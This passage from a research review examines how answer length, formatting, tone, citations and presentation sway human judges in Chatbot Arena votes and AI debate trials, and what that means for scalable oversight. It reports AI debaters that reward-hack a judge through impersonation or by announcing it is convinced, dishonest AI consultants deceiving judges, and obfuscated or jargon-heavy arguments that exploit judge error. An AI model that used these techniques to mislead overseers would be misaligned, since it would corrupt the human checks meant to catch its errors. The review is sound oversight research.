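Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning votes. For length, LMSYS divides the difference by the combined length of the two answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60), but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalises the results to put the four features on a common scale. It estimated the coefficients with all four features in the formula, with formatting alone, and with length alone.

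| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. The coefficient for lists falls by more than two-thirds once the formula includes length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

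Suppose two answers are equally good and have the same formatting, but A has 390 tokens and B has 210. The difference divided by the total is 180/600, or 0.3, which we can assume is exactly one unit after normalising. The predicted share of votes for A is then 1/(1 + exp[−0.249]), or 56.2%, instead of 50%. This advantage from length equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 34 points between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. If A were also one unit ahead in lists, headings and bold text, its share would rise only to 58.0%.

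Several models changed rank when LMSYS introduced the correction. The table shows some of their ranks before and after, for all questions and for a category of harder ones.

| Model | All questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
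| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Five models had shared sixth place before the correction, so a small change in score could move a model several places. Claude 3 Opus rose to 14th when LMSYS corrected for length alone and to 8th when it corrected for formatting alone. The model may have lost more votes because of its plain formatting than because of its short answers, although the formatting coefficients also include some of the effect of length when the formula leaves length out.

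### Tone, and the method since 2024

Arena later also corrected its ranking for the number of emojis and the tone of each answer, which an AI model classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones. This is a raw win rate, so part of it may come from better models having a more cheerful tone. After these corrections, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The site said Meta had customised that version of Llama "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers therefore have a reason to give voters the style they like, and are able to do so.

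Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for style. LMArena found in its 2025 analysis that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time, but they don't seem to carry over to every kind of question. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for search in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

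In May 2026 Arena extended the formula again. It had begun to turn 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through, and in these votes it found a bias towards the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Position, unlike length, can't make an answer better, so if Arena assigns the sides at random, the bias towards the left is cleaner evidence that presentation affects votes than any of the style coefficients. The changelog doesn't give the size of this bias.

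### Citations in search answers

Some chatbots search the web and cite pages to support their answers. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of such answers over seven weeks and added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, much as LMSYS had done. Longer answers received more votes (a coefficient of 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). By the same calculation as before, a one-unit increase in the citation measure would raise an answer's share of the votes from 50% to about 55%.

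The researchers then used an AI system to check, in roughly 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The number of irrelevant citations was associated with preference about as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as the number of supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no reliable effect.

People may well count citations without opening them, since checking half a dozen links takes far longer than reading the answer. But answers with more citations usually also make more claims, and voters may have liked the claims. The number of claims also predicted persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing different people the same answer with relevant links, irrelevant links or no links.

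### Whether style misleads voters

All these coefficients are hard to interpret, mainly because longer answers may be better. The formula partly addresses this by giving each model its own strength term, so the length coefficient doesn't simply reflect strong models writing more. It depends on whether a model does better than usual when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's. But a model's longer answers may still be its better ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps could make an answer both longer and more accurate.

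Suppose that on half of all questions the longer answer contains something useful that the shorter one lacks, and 62% of voters prefer it. On the other half, the extra words are padding and voters split evenly. The longer answer then wins 56% of the time, as in the earlier example, although no voter has favoured length for its own sake. The records would look much the same if voters slightly favoured longer answers regardless of their content.

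Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.156 for questions that asked for a simple fact, less than half the coefficient for all questions. This suggests that how much voters favor longer answers depends on what they asked. Style control may therefore correct too much. If some of the extra length is useful detail, the correction takes credit away from models that provide it, and the corrected ranking, like the uncorrected one, doesn't rank models by accuracy.

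Experiments that assign length at random avoid this problem, but those by Steyvers and colleagues and by Costello and colleagues gave mixed results.

People could prefer longer answers for their own sake without being wrong more often. Suppose a judge picks the correct one of two equally long answers 70% of the time, and length has the effect that LMSYS estimated. The judge is then right 65% of the time if the wrong answer is one unit longer, and 75% if the correct answer is. If length is unrelated to correctness, the two cases nearly cancel out and overall accuracy stays at about 70%. Accuracy falls if wrong answers are systematically longer, which could happen if developers train a model on these votes and it learns to pad the answers it can't get right.

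The voting records don't include correct answers, and many of the questions don't have one, so nobody can calculate d′ or calibration from them. Only 19% of the questions in *Search Arena* were simple requests for facts. Others asked for recommendations, analysis or creative writing. When three experts looked at 100 of the votes, they agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may be due to voters' mistakes, but Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who asked a question knows exactly what they wanted.

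Voters also differ from the overseers of AI systems because they choose their own questions, little depends on their verdicts, and the answers they read are short. Average answer length in *Search Arena* ranged from 168 words for factual questions to 423 for creative writing. At 240 words a minute, a voter could read two average creative writing answers in about three and a half minutes, while a 5,000-word debate transcript would take about 21. Length might have more influence on a judge who has no time to read everything, or less on one who finds the transcript tiresome. An equal word limit for both debaters would mostly prevent length from favoring either one, and the small coefficients for headings, lists and bold text give little reason to worry about those features.

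### Standards that change over time

The votes also provide unusually good evidence of how people's standards shift. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models that never changed, such as two dated versions that their developers had frozen. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet among votes with a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat through 2024.

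People probably got used to better AI and expected more. The same voters became harsher over time, and adjusting for language, difficulty and subject tags made little difference (1.63 points a month). Chen and colleagues had no access to the questions themselves, though, so people might also have been asking harder ones.

For oversight, this is a reason to be careful with verdicts on a single argument. A judge in consultancy decides whether one argument is good enough, and that standard may change from year to year. A debate judge only decides which side is better, which may be a steadier judgment. Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy for shifting standards. They used votes on other unchanged pairs to estimate each month's drift and subtracted it, which cut the average trend for a model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. An oversight team could similarly mix a few old arguments with known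 answers into each month's work.

To test the effect of style, a site like Arena could also take questions with settled answers, generate one correct and one incorrect reply to each, and randomly choose which one to pad or format. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. If those trials included such pairs, LMSYS could measure how often padding makes a voter choose the incorrect reply.

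## Trials in which people judged AI debates

In a debate trial, unlike in votes on chatbot answers, researchers know which side is right and can count how often judges choose it. Researchers have run only a handful of these trials with human judges, and most used transcripts of about 1,000 words or fewer.

### Early experiments with human debaters

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates that OpenAI had run between people, mostly about simple but counterintuitive physics questions. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, they ran into a problem they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with many parts. Both debaters knew the argument was wrong, but neither could confidently say which part contained the mistake. Irving seems to have had this problem in mind when he told 80,000 Hours about complicated false arguments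 that won.

Suppose an argument has 50 steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and the honest debater has no idea which. Each step is 98% likely to be right, so the honest debater can't credibly attack any of them. A judge who checks five steps at random has a 10% chance of including the bad one. The judge can't reject every 50-step argument, because some sound arguments are just as long. A slower voice or a replay button would help little, since even people who know the subject miss the flaw.

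These experiments were small and used tricky questions because they were meant to find where debate fails. Two later trials measured judges' accuracy and found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had people write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to a question about a long passage. Judges saw both arguments and had limited time to scan the passage, and the arguments did not make them more accurate.

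Real debates include replies, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired professional writers to add counter-arguments. They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot with 32 and gave them up to five minutes for each verdict. Judges always saw the passage and short extracts from it, and in one condition they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. With only a weak incentive to abstain when unsure, judges gave the right answer 74.8% of the time without the arguments and 72.2% with them, a difference that was not significant. With a stronger incentive, the share of wrong answers was almost the same in both conditions (13.7% and 13.3%).

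These judges could look for the answer themselves, so they may have paid little attention to the debaters. An overseer who can't redo an AI system's work doesn't have that option. Neither trial included consultancy.

### Debates about stories the judge could not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues had people judge debates over questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which only the debaters could read. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words.

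Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant (p = .04). When GPT-4 played the debaters or the consultant, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a reliable difference. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. As a dishonest consultant, it fooled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

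The trial with the best results used AI debaters throughout. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions from the same collection of stories. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. The 21 judges had completed a week of training and a week of selection. Each debate had three rounds, and no transcript exceeded 900 words.

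Judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% in consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Khan and colleagues also compared a fixed format, in which the judge read a finished transcript, with an interactive format, in which the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. In fixed consultancies, another AI model had already asked the questions. Debate judges were equally accurate in both formats, although the researchers had expected interaction to help them resolve their doubts.

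This result helps explain why the 2022 trials found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debates worked better because they had more rounds, judges could ask questions, and judges could not read the story. If questions make no difference, the other two explanations become more likely. The trials also differed in what they compared debate with. Parrish and colleagues compared it with reading only the passage, while the later researchers compared it with hearing one possibly dishonest expert.

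### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues used factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. People are more likely to have prior views about these than about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, citing sources, and judges could ask questions during three rounds. A session took about 11 minutes.

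Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher in debate than in consultancy. Among sceptics the gap was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

The paper's figures are detailed enough to calculate discrimination (d′) and the acceptance threshold (c) for consultancy. The table compares GPT-4o with the two kinds of consultant in Michael and colleagues' trial. The 88% for human consultants is an estimate based on the overall accuracy and dishonest consultants' success rate.

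| Consultant | Judges accept a correct answer | Judges accept an incorrect answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on stories | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4, on stories | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, on COVID-19 | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

Judges leaned towards believing human consultants and GPT-4o, but leaned slightly towards disbelieving GPT-4. Judges who caught GPT-4 in a few clumsy lies may have become suspicious of it in general. With GPT-4o on COVID-19, judges accepted too much and were worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

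The judges were also overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. The 0-to-100 confidence scale may be part of the problem. Some judges gave their chosen answer a confidence below 40, which makes no sense as a probability when there are only two answers.

Carro and colleagues tested people with weaker opinions, using the debates described earlier, which were at most 600 words long. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions. The main comparison was between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant.

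| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement in debate was statistically significant (p = .028). But these judges started below chance, so their accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% even if they were only guessing. Guessing doesn't explain the whole improvement, because 35% of the people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 11% of those who began with the right answer gave it up. In consultancy the corresponding figures were 41% and 44%, so people became much more confident even though they were no more likely to switch to the right answer than away from it.

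The final scores are less impressive than the improvement. A simple test gives a p-value of about .14 for the difference between 57.6% and chance, and about .25 for the difference between debate and consultancy. Two other groups read debates and then discussed them, either with other people or with AI models. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points after the debate, but neither rise was significant. Across all 324 people in the three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is worthwhile but smaller than the 16-point rise in the headline result. The discussions afterwards added almost nothing to accuracy.

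### Word limits and quotations

The researchers limited the length of arguments for different reasons. Carro and colleagues wanted to hold people's attention. Michael and colleagues chose 750 characters because debaters in their pilots didn't use all the space when the limit was longer and struggled to make a complete argument when it was shorter. Khan and colleagues wanted to give judges the same number of words in debate and consultancy, and to stop AI judges from rewarding longer arguments.

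Before their main trial, Khan and colleagues tested human judges on debates of two lengths, with arguments of either 80–110 or 300–350 words (roughly 600 or 2,000 words for a whole debate). Accuracy in fixed debates stayed between 86% and 92% across all the preliminary and main experiments with GPT-4 models, so tripling the length seems to have had no dramatic effect. In a survey of 16 judges, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge and 38% saw no difference. The judges were trained and earned $35 an hour, and people recruited online for a single short task might have less patience.

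Quotations probably mattered more than length, since 81% of judges in the same survey said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. The software compared each quotation with the story and highlighted exact matches in green and the rest in yellow. Unlike the highlights that made students accept more wrong answers, these colours gave judges information they couldn't get any other way.

A green quotation shows only that the words are in the story, so a dishonest debater can still mislead with real quotations. In the trial by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than human debaters (402 characters against 362), yet the consultants' judges were less accurate. Quotations can also fail to help when an honest debater chooses them badly, which Khan and colleagues found in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong.

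One experiment with AI judges compared debaters who could use only quotations, only their own words, or both. The judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with the debaters' own words alone. If people respond similarly, much of a dishonest debater's advantage comes from the prose around the evidence. Nobody has run this comparison with human judges, who might find a bare list of quotations hard to follow.

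A spoken debate would need another way to mark verified quotations, such as a separate voice or a tone. It would also lose the side panel that Michael and colleagues gave their judges, which listed every quotation in the order it appeared in the story. Judges could use the panel to see how quotations from different rounds fitted together without remembering them.

### Style, attention and time

Michael and colleagues read the debates and consultancies between people in which the judge chose the wrong answer, and noted the likely causes of each mistake. A mistake could have several causes. Judging from their percentages, they read 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

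| Likely cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 3 | 2 |
| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 2 | 2 |

Style therefore contributed to at most five of the 24 mistakes in debate. But this count doesn't measure style's overall influence on judges, because it leaves out cases where the honest debater is also the smoother writer and style pushes the judge towards the right answer. The researchers also had to infer the causes of mistakes from transcripts and feedback, and judges may not know that a confident tone affected them.

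Inattention is a more obvious problem. Judges missed clear arguments even though the transcripts were only about 1,000 words long and stayed on the screen. In Khan and colleagues' trial, judges had misread the debate or overlooked key evidence in 25% of the debates they got wrong. People would probably miss at least as much in a transcript five times as long, or in a recording.

Time may be part of the explanation, but the trials provide little evidence about it. Khan and colleagues report more than 1,000 hours of judging and 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. A 900-word transcript takes under four minutes to read, so the judges seem to have had time to reread, think and write the explanation the researchers asked for. In the pilot for the two-turn trial, the better judges had no time limit and spent a median of 73 seconds on the first arguments and 56 seconds on the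 counter-arguments. These averages don't show whether slower judges were more accurate.

Carro and colleagues excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished very quickly. This is sensible in an experiment, but it means their results describe people who read at least moderately carefully.

To discourage judges from dragging out a debate, Michael and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from their score for each extra round. The rest of the score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, so a judge who answered 50% at the start and left would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with a human consultant. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty lowered the average consultancy score by only about 0.15. Even without the penalty, the average judge would have scored slightly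 better by answering 50% and not listening to the consultant, because confident mistakes score very low on a logarithmic scale.

### The order of speakers

Order could affect a verdict because judges may give extra weight to the first or last thing they read, and because a debater who writes second can respond to the first. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that taking turns can favour the second speaker. In their experiment, both debaters wrote each round at the same time, and the researchers prepared every debate in both orders. Khan and colleagues also had both sides write at the same time.

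In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, then took turns. The researchers wanted to keep the first speaker from framing the whole question, and to make the dishonest debater invent a story without seeing the honest debater's statement. Taking turns after that made the exchange easier to follow.

The order of the answers had very little effect on human judges in Khan and colleagues' trial, and less than when they had no debate to read. The transcripts were short enough to scroll through in a few seconds. A listener who has just heard the second debater may remember the first less clearly, so order could matter more in audio, especially with long turns. Randomising the order keeps the average result fair to both sides, but order can still bias an individual verdict.

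Delays between turns can also reveal which debater is dishonest. Dishonest debaters in the trial by Michael and colleagues often took longer to write, presumably because inventing a case is harder than reporting one. The software therefore held back each speech until both were ready. Otherwise, judges might have guessed correctly more often by noticing the delay, which wouldn't help them against a dishonest debater who wrote faster.

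### The missing experiment

| Trial | What judges saw | Could judges interact? | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Arguments, counter-arguments and the passage | No | 72% | – |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 1,000 words with verified quotations | Yes | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The same format | Yes | 78% | 80% |
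| Khan and colleagues | Up to 900 words with verified quotations | In one of two formats | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds with cited sources | Yes | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Up to 600 words in debate | Only in consultancy | 58% | 49% |

This table does not show how presentation affects judges' accuracy. Judges of 900-word debates were right 88% of the time and judges of 600-word debates 58%. The shorter debates may have left out too much, but the 900-word debates also had verified quotations, trained judges, different debaters and questions that nobody had opinions about. Any of these could explain the gap, and with so few trials no statistical adjustment can separate them.

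Comparing debate with consultancy within one trial removes some of these differences but not all. Debate adds an opponent, who introduces new facts. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the format also differed, because people read the debate as a fixed text but talked to the consultant in a live chat. Some of the extra confidence after consultancy could come from taking part in a conversation.

Khan and colleagues' comparison of fixed and interactive debates comes closest to a test of pacing. In the interactive format, judges received one round at a time and usually waited 30 to 60 seconds for the next. But the judges' questions also changed what the debaters wrote, and the researchers generated a new transcript for every judge, even when the debate topic and format were the same. The identical accuracy in the two formats could mean that neither the pauses nor the questions had an effect,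 or that one raised accuracy and the other lowered it.

None of these researchers describe randomly assigning judges to read, hear or watch the same AI debate, or to receive it at different speeds. Such an experiment may exist, because the only search for recent trials was one arXiv query for debates with human judges from June 2025 onwards. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, describes a suitable design. All its participants take part in open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend, and some also receive an intervention. A test of presentation would similarly keep the debate fixed and change only the medium or the speed.

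Testing whether people judge short debates less accurately when they listen than when they read wouldn't take much of the judges' time. Suppose readers are right 88% of the time and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 83% among listeners. If verdicts are independent, they would need about 775 from readers and 775 from listeners. With 900-word debates, that comes to roughly 126 hours of reading and listening, plus time to think, compared with the 1,000 hours that Khan and colleagues' judges spent. The same test with 10,000-word debates would take about 1,400 hours.

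## What the evidence implies for oversight protocols

In a debate, an opponent can point out a flaw that the judge missed, but may not be able to protect the judge from a distracting voice or a recording that moves too fast. Whether debate helps therefore depends on how presentation affects the judge, and a small model makes this dependence easier to see.

### An illustrative model

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. A credence of p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0.5 becomes 0 and anything above 0.5 becomes positive. Suppose a judge starts a debate undecided and ends it with

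log-odds for the right answer = e × (difference in argument strength) + f × (difference in fluency)

Both differences are the right side's score minus the wrong side's. The number e is how strongly the judge responds to good arguments, and f is how strongly the judge responds to fluency. The values below are invented and assume that the right side's argument is stronger by 1 and that f is 0.8.

| Situation | Log-odds | Credence in the right answer |
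|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally fluent, e = 1 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| The medium halves e | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| The wrong side is more fluent by 1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Both problems at once | −0.3 | 0.43 |

If both debaters use a pleasant synthetic voice that makes every argument more believable, the difference in fluency is still zero and the credence stays at 0.73. Debate therefore cancels any shift common to both sides. It does not correct for unequal fluency or for a lower e, because a judge who loses track of recorded arguments does so for both sides.

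A consultant has no opponent whose fluency could offset their own. If the judge learns nothing from the argument itself, the same fluency credit of 0.8 raises an undecided judge's probability for the consultant's answer from 0.50 to 0.69. When half the consultants are wrong, these judges become more confident but no more accurate, much as judges did in Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition.

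Some earlier results suggest realistic values, if the formula also describes the share of judges who choose correctly. The gap González and colleagues found between reading and hearing a whole passage is a fall of about 30% in log-odds, and the fall for Geipel and Keysar's syllogisms is about 60%. Halving e is therefore within the range of the evidence, although all of this material lasted less than a minute. The value of 0.8 for fluency looks too high for ordinary differences in style, since a typical difference in length was associated with a shift of only about 0.25 in Chatbot Arena's votes.

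### An experiment on rhetoric in AI debates

The most direct estimate for debates comes from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of 369 people read one AI-written debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story they hadn't read. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies, or anchor the judge's view to earlier information. The rewritten side had the right answer in some debates and the wrong one in others.

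The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), or about 0.35 in log-odds when judges are otherwise evenly split. In the model above, giving the wrong side that advantage would lower the judge's credence from 0.73 to 0.66, not to 0.55. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

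Some of these changes affected the substance of the arguments as well as their presentation. The longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason, for example, and a fallacy is a defect in the argument itself. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away from it. Ordinary differences in style would therefore probably matter less. But a debater trained on thousands of human verdicts might find techniques that work better than these.

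Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the cases against the suspects accused first may have been stronger. Either way, judges could hardly tell who was right, since they chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong.

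If rhetoric shifts judges' log-odds by a fixed amount, it changes the most verdicts when their accuracy is near 50%. A shift that lowers accuracy from 50% to about 40% would lower it from 90% to only about 86%. A protocol that helps people follow the argument would therefore also reduce the damage from rhetoric.

Recognising the technique may help too. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

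### What training rewards

Developers would use judges' verdicts to train the debaters, so the debaters would learn to do whatever wins. When e is 1 and f is 0.8, a debater gains as much from one unit of fluency as from 0.8 units of strength. If a poor medium halves e, one unit of fluency gains as much as 1.6 units of strength. Training would therefore favour style more when judges find the argument harder to follow.

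If both debaters are copies of one model, they may learn to argue equally fluently. This depends on whether wrong answers are as easy to argue fluently as right ones. Wrong answers could be easier because a debater who invents evidence can choose a tidy story, or harder because the story has to fit the facts the opponent quotes. Researchers could test this easily by asking people to rate each side's fluency in existing transcripts without telling them which answers are correct.

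Experiments with AI judges show that the incentive is real. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training models on the verdicts of an AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as impersonation and announcing that the judge was convinced. In a summary of the same title for general readers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that adding an opponent reduced such behaviour.

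When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the first debater reply to the opponent brought its accuracy almost back up to what a stronger judge reached without that reply. But the weakened judge still got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as training continued, at about the same rate as the stronger one. An opponent and an extra turn seem to make a judge harder to exploit, but not impossible. Different tricks may work on people, and no comparable training run has used human judges at this scale.

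### Theories of systematic judge error

Theoretical work on debate usually treats the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers any question. Random errors are fairly easy to handle, since a protocol can repeat the question. Errors caused by presentation are harder to handle because many judges make the same ones.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes the weaker assumption that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. It adds a rule to a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob picks at most a fraction ε of the questions, and whenever the debate depends on the judge's answer to one of them, he may replace that answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any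 judge errors within that limit.

It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often human judges are wrong. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate into that 1%. Changing how questions are presented is an obvious way to do this. If judges assess plainly worded questions well and jargon-filled ones badly, debaters will learn to use jargon, and a low error rate on ordinary questions will no longer show that judges are reliable in debates.

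A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure ε when the right answers are unknown. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This second method would find the most caution that still allows useful progress, but it wouldn't measure how often judges are wrong.

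Part of the error due to presentation is easier to measure. If most judges answer yes to a question in one format and no in another, one majority must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. So if 10% of yes-or-no questions get different majority verdicts in the two formats, the average error rate of those verdicts across all the questions and both formats must be at least 5%. The true rate could be much higher, because the comparison can't detect mistakes that judges make in both formats.

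AISI requests a similar test in its research agenda. Oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that a small change in the inputs should not produce a very different result. AISI asks researchers to test this with people, and says it knows of no earlier work. Changing the typeface, voice or speaking order would be a good first test, because it leaves the reasons for a conclusion unchanged.

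For a single important decision, an organisation could test directly whether presentation changes judges' verdicts. If one version of a debate convinces 70% of judges and another convinces 50%, the organisation would need about 93 judges per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reading a 10,000-word transcript would take these judges about 130 hours in total. This seems practical before releasing a powerful system, but not for each of the thousands of verdicts that developers might use in training.

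### Self-paced text, length limits and a common style

Self-paced text is the best-supported choice, and its drawbacks are small. It keeps e higher by letting judges reread, and it avoids the differences in voice and speaking rate that could make one debater seem more certain. The main drawback is that people can skim. Liu and colleagues set a minimum time before participants could move on from each turn, and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. A minimum time is easy to add, but judges may not spend it reading. Judges who need audio could have a pause button and a transcript.

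Equal length limits prevent a debater from winning by writing more, but they favor a debater whose false claims take fewer words to make than to refute. If a false claim takes 30 words and a refutation takes 60, a dishonest debater can make ten claims in a 300-word turn and the opponent can answer only five. One solution is to limit the number of claims too. Tight limits may also cut off useful exchanges. In a survey of 16 judges reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

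An AI editor could also rewrite both sides in one plain style. In the model, removing the wrong side's advantage in fluency raises the judge's credence from 0.55 back to 0.73. But an editor may drop a qualification, repair a muddled step or favour one side. The protocol could let each debater reject a rewrite that changes the meaning of its argument, although debaters might use this right to keep their most persuasive phrases. Rewriting could also remove useful evidence, such as the self-contradictions that revealed some wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The trials with human judges haven't tested this remedy, so adopting it without checking what gets lost would be risky.

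Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, as legal scholars have proposed for courts. Judges would assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a side. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. People who reason better may focus on physical evidence anyway, so the gap doesn't show that a checklist would help. Still, a checklist would take only a few minutes and seems unlikely to do much harm.

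### Splitting an argument into short questions

A judge who answers one short question at a time has less to remember and less prose to be swayed by. In theory, very little reading may be enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. For a problem that a circuit of size s can compute, the number is at most log(s) + 3. With logarithms to base 2, the judge would need to inspect at most 23 bits for a circuit of a million logic gates. However, these are formal problems and the judge reads each bit perfectly, whereas a person has to interpret sentences.

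*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains when checking a few pieces of an argument is enough. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing a lie. Eleven such checks would catch her more than 95% of the time.

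If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can win by showing that her argument is this sensitive to errors. It seems reasonable to hold safety assessments to the same standard, since an argument that fails if a judge misreads any one of 50 steps shouldn't persuade anybody to release a dangerous system.

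The number of runs needed rises quickly when each paper's correctness depends on further claims that the debaters also have to split. With three levels and a one in four chance at each, a single run catches a lie one time in 64, so a 95% chance of catching it takes about 190 runs. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 questions at the bottom of a tree that splits 99 ways three times. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes an earlier protocol that handles the same class of problems but guarantees correct results only on average across questions. Li and colleagues' guarantee covers each question individually, which is more useful for a single high-stakes decision.

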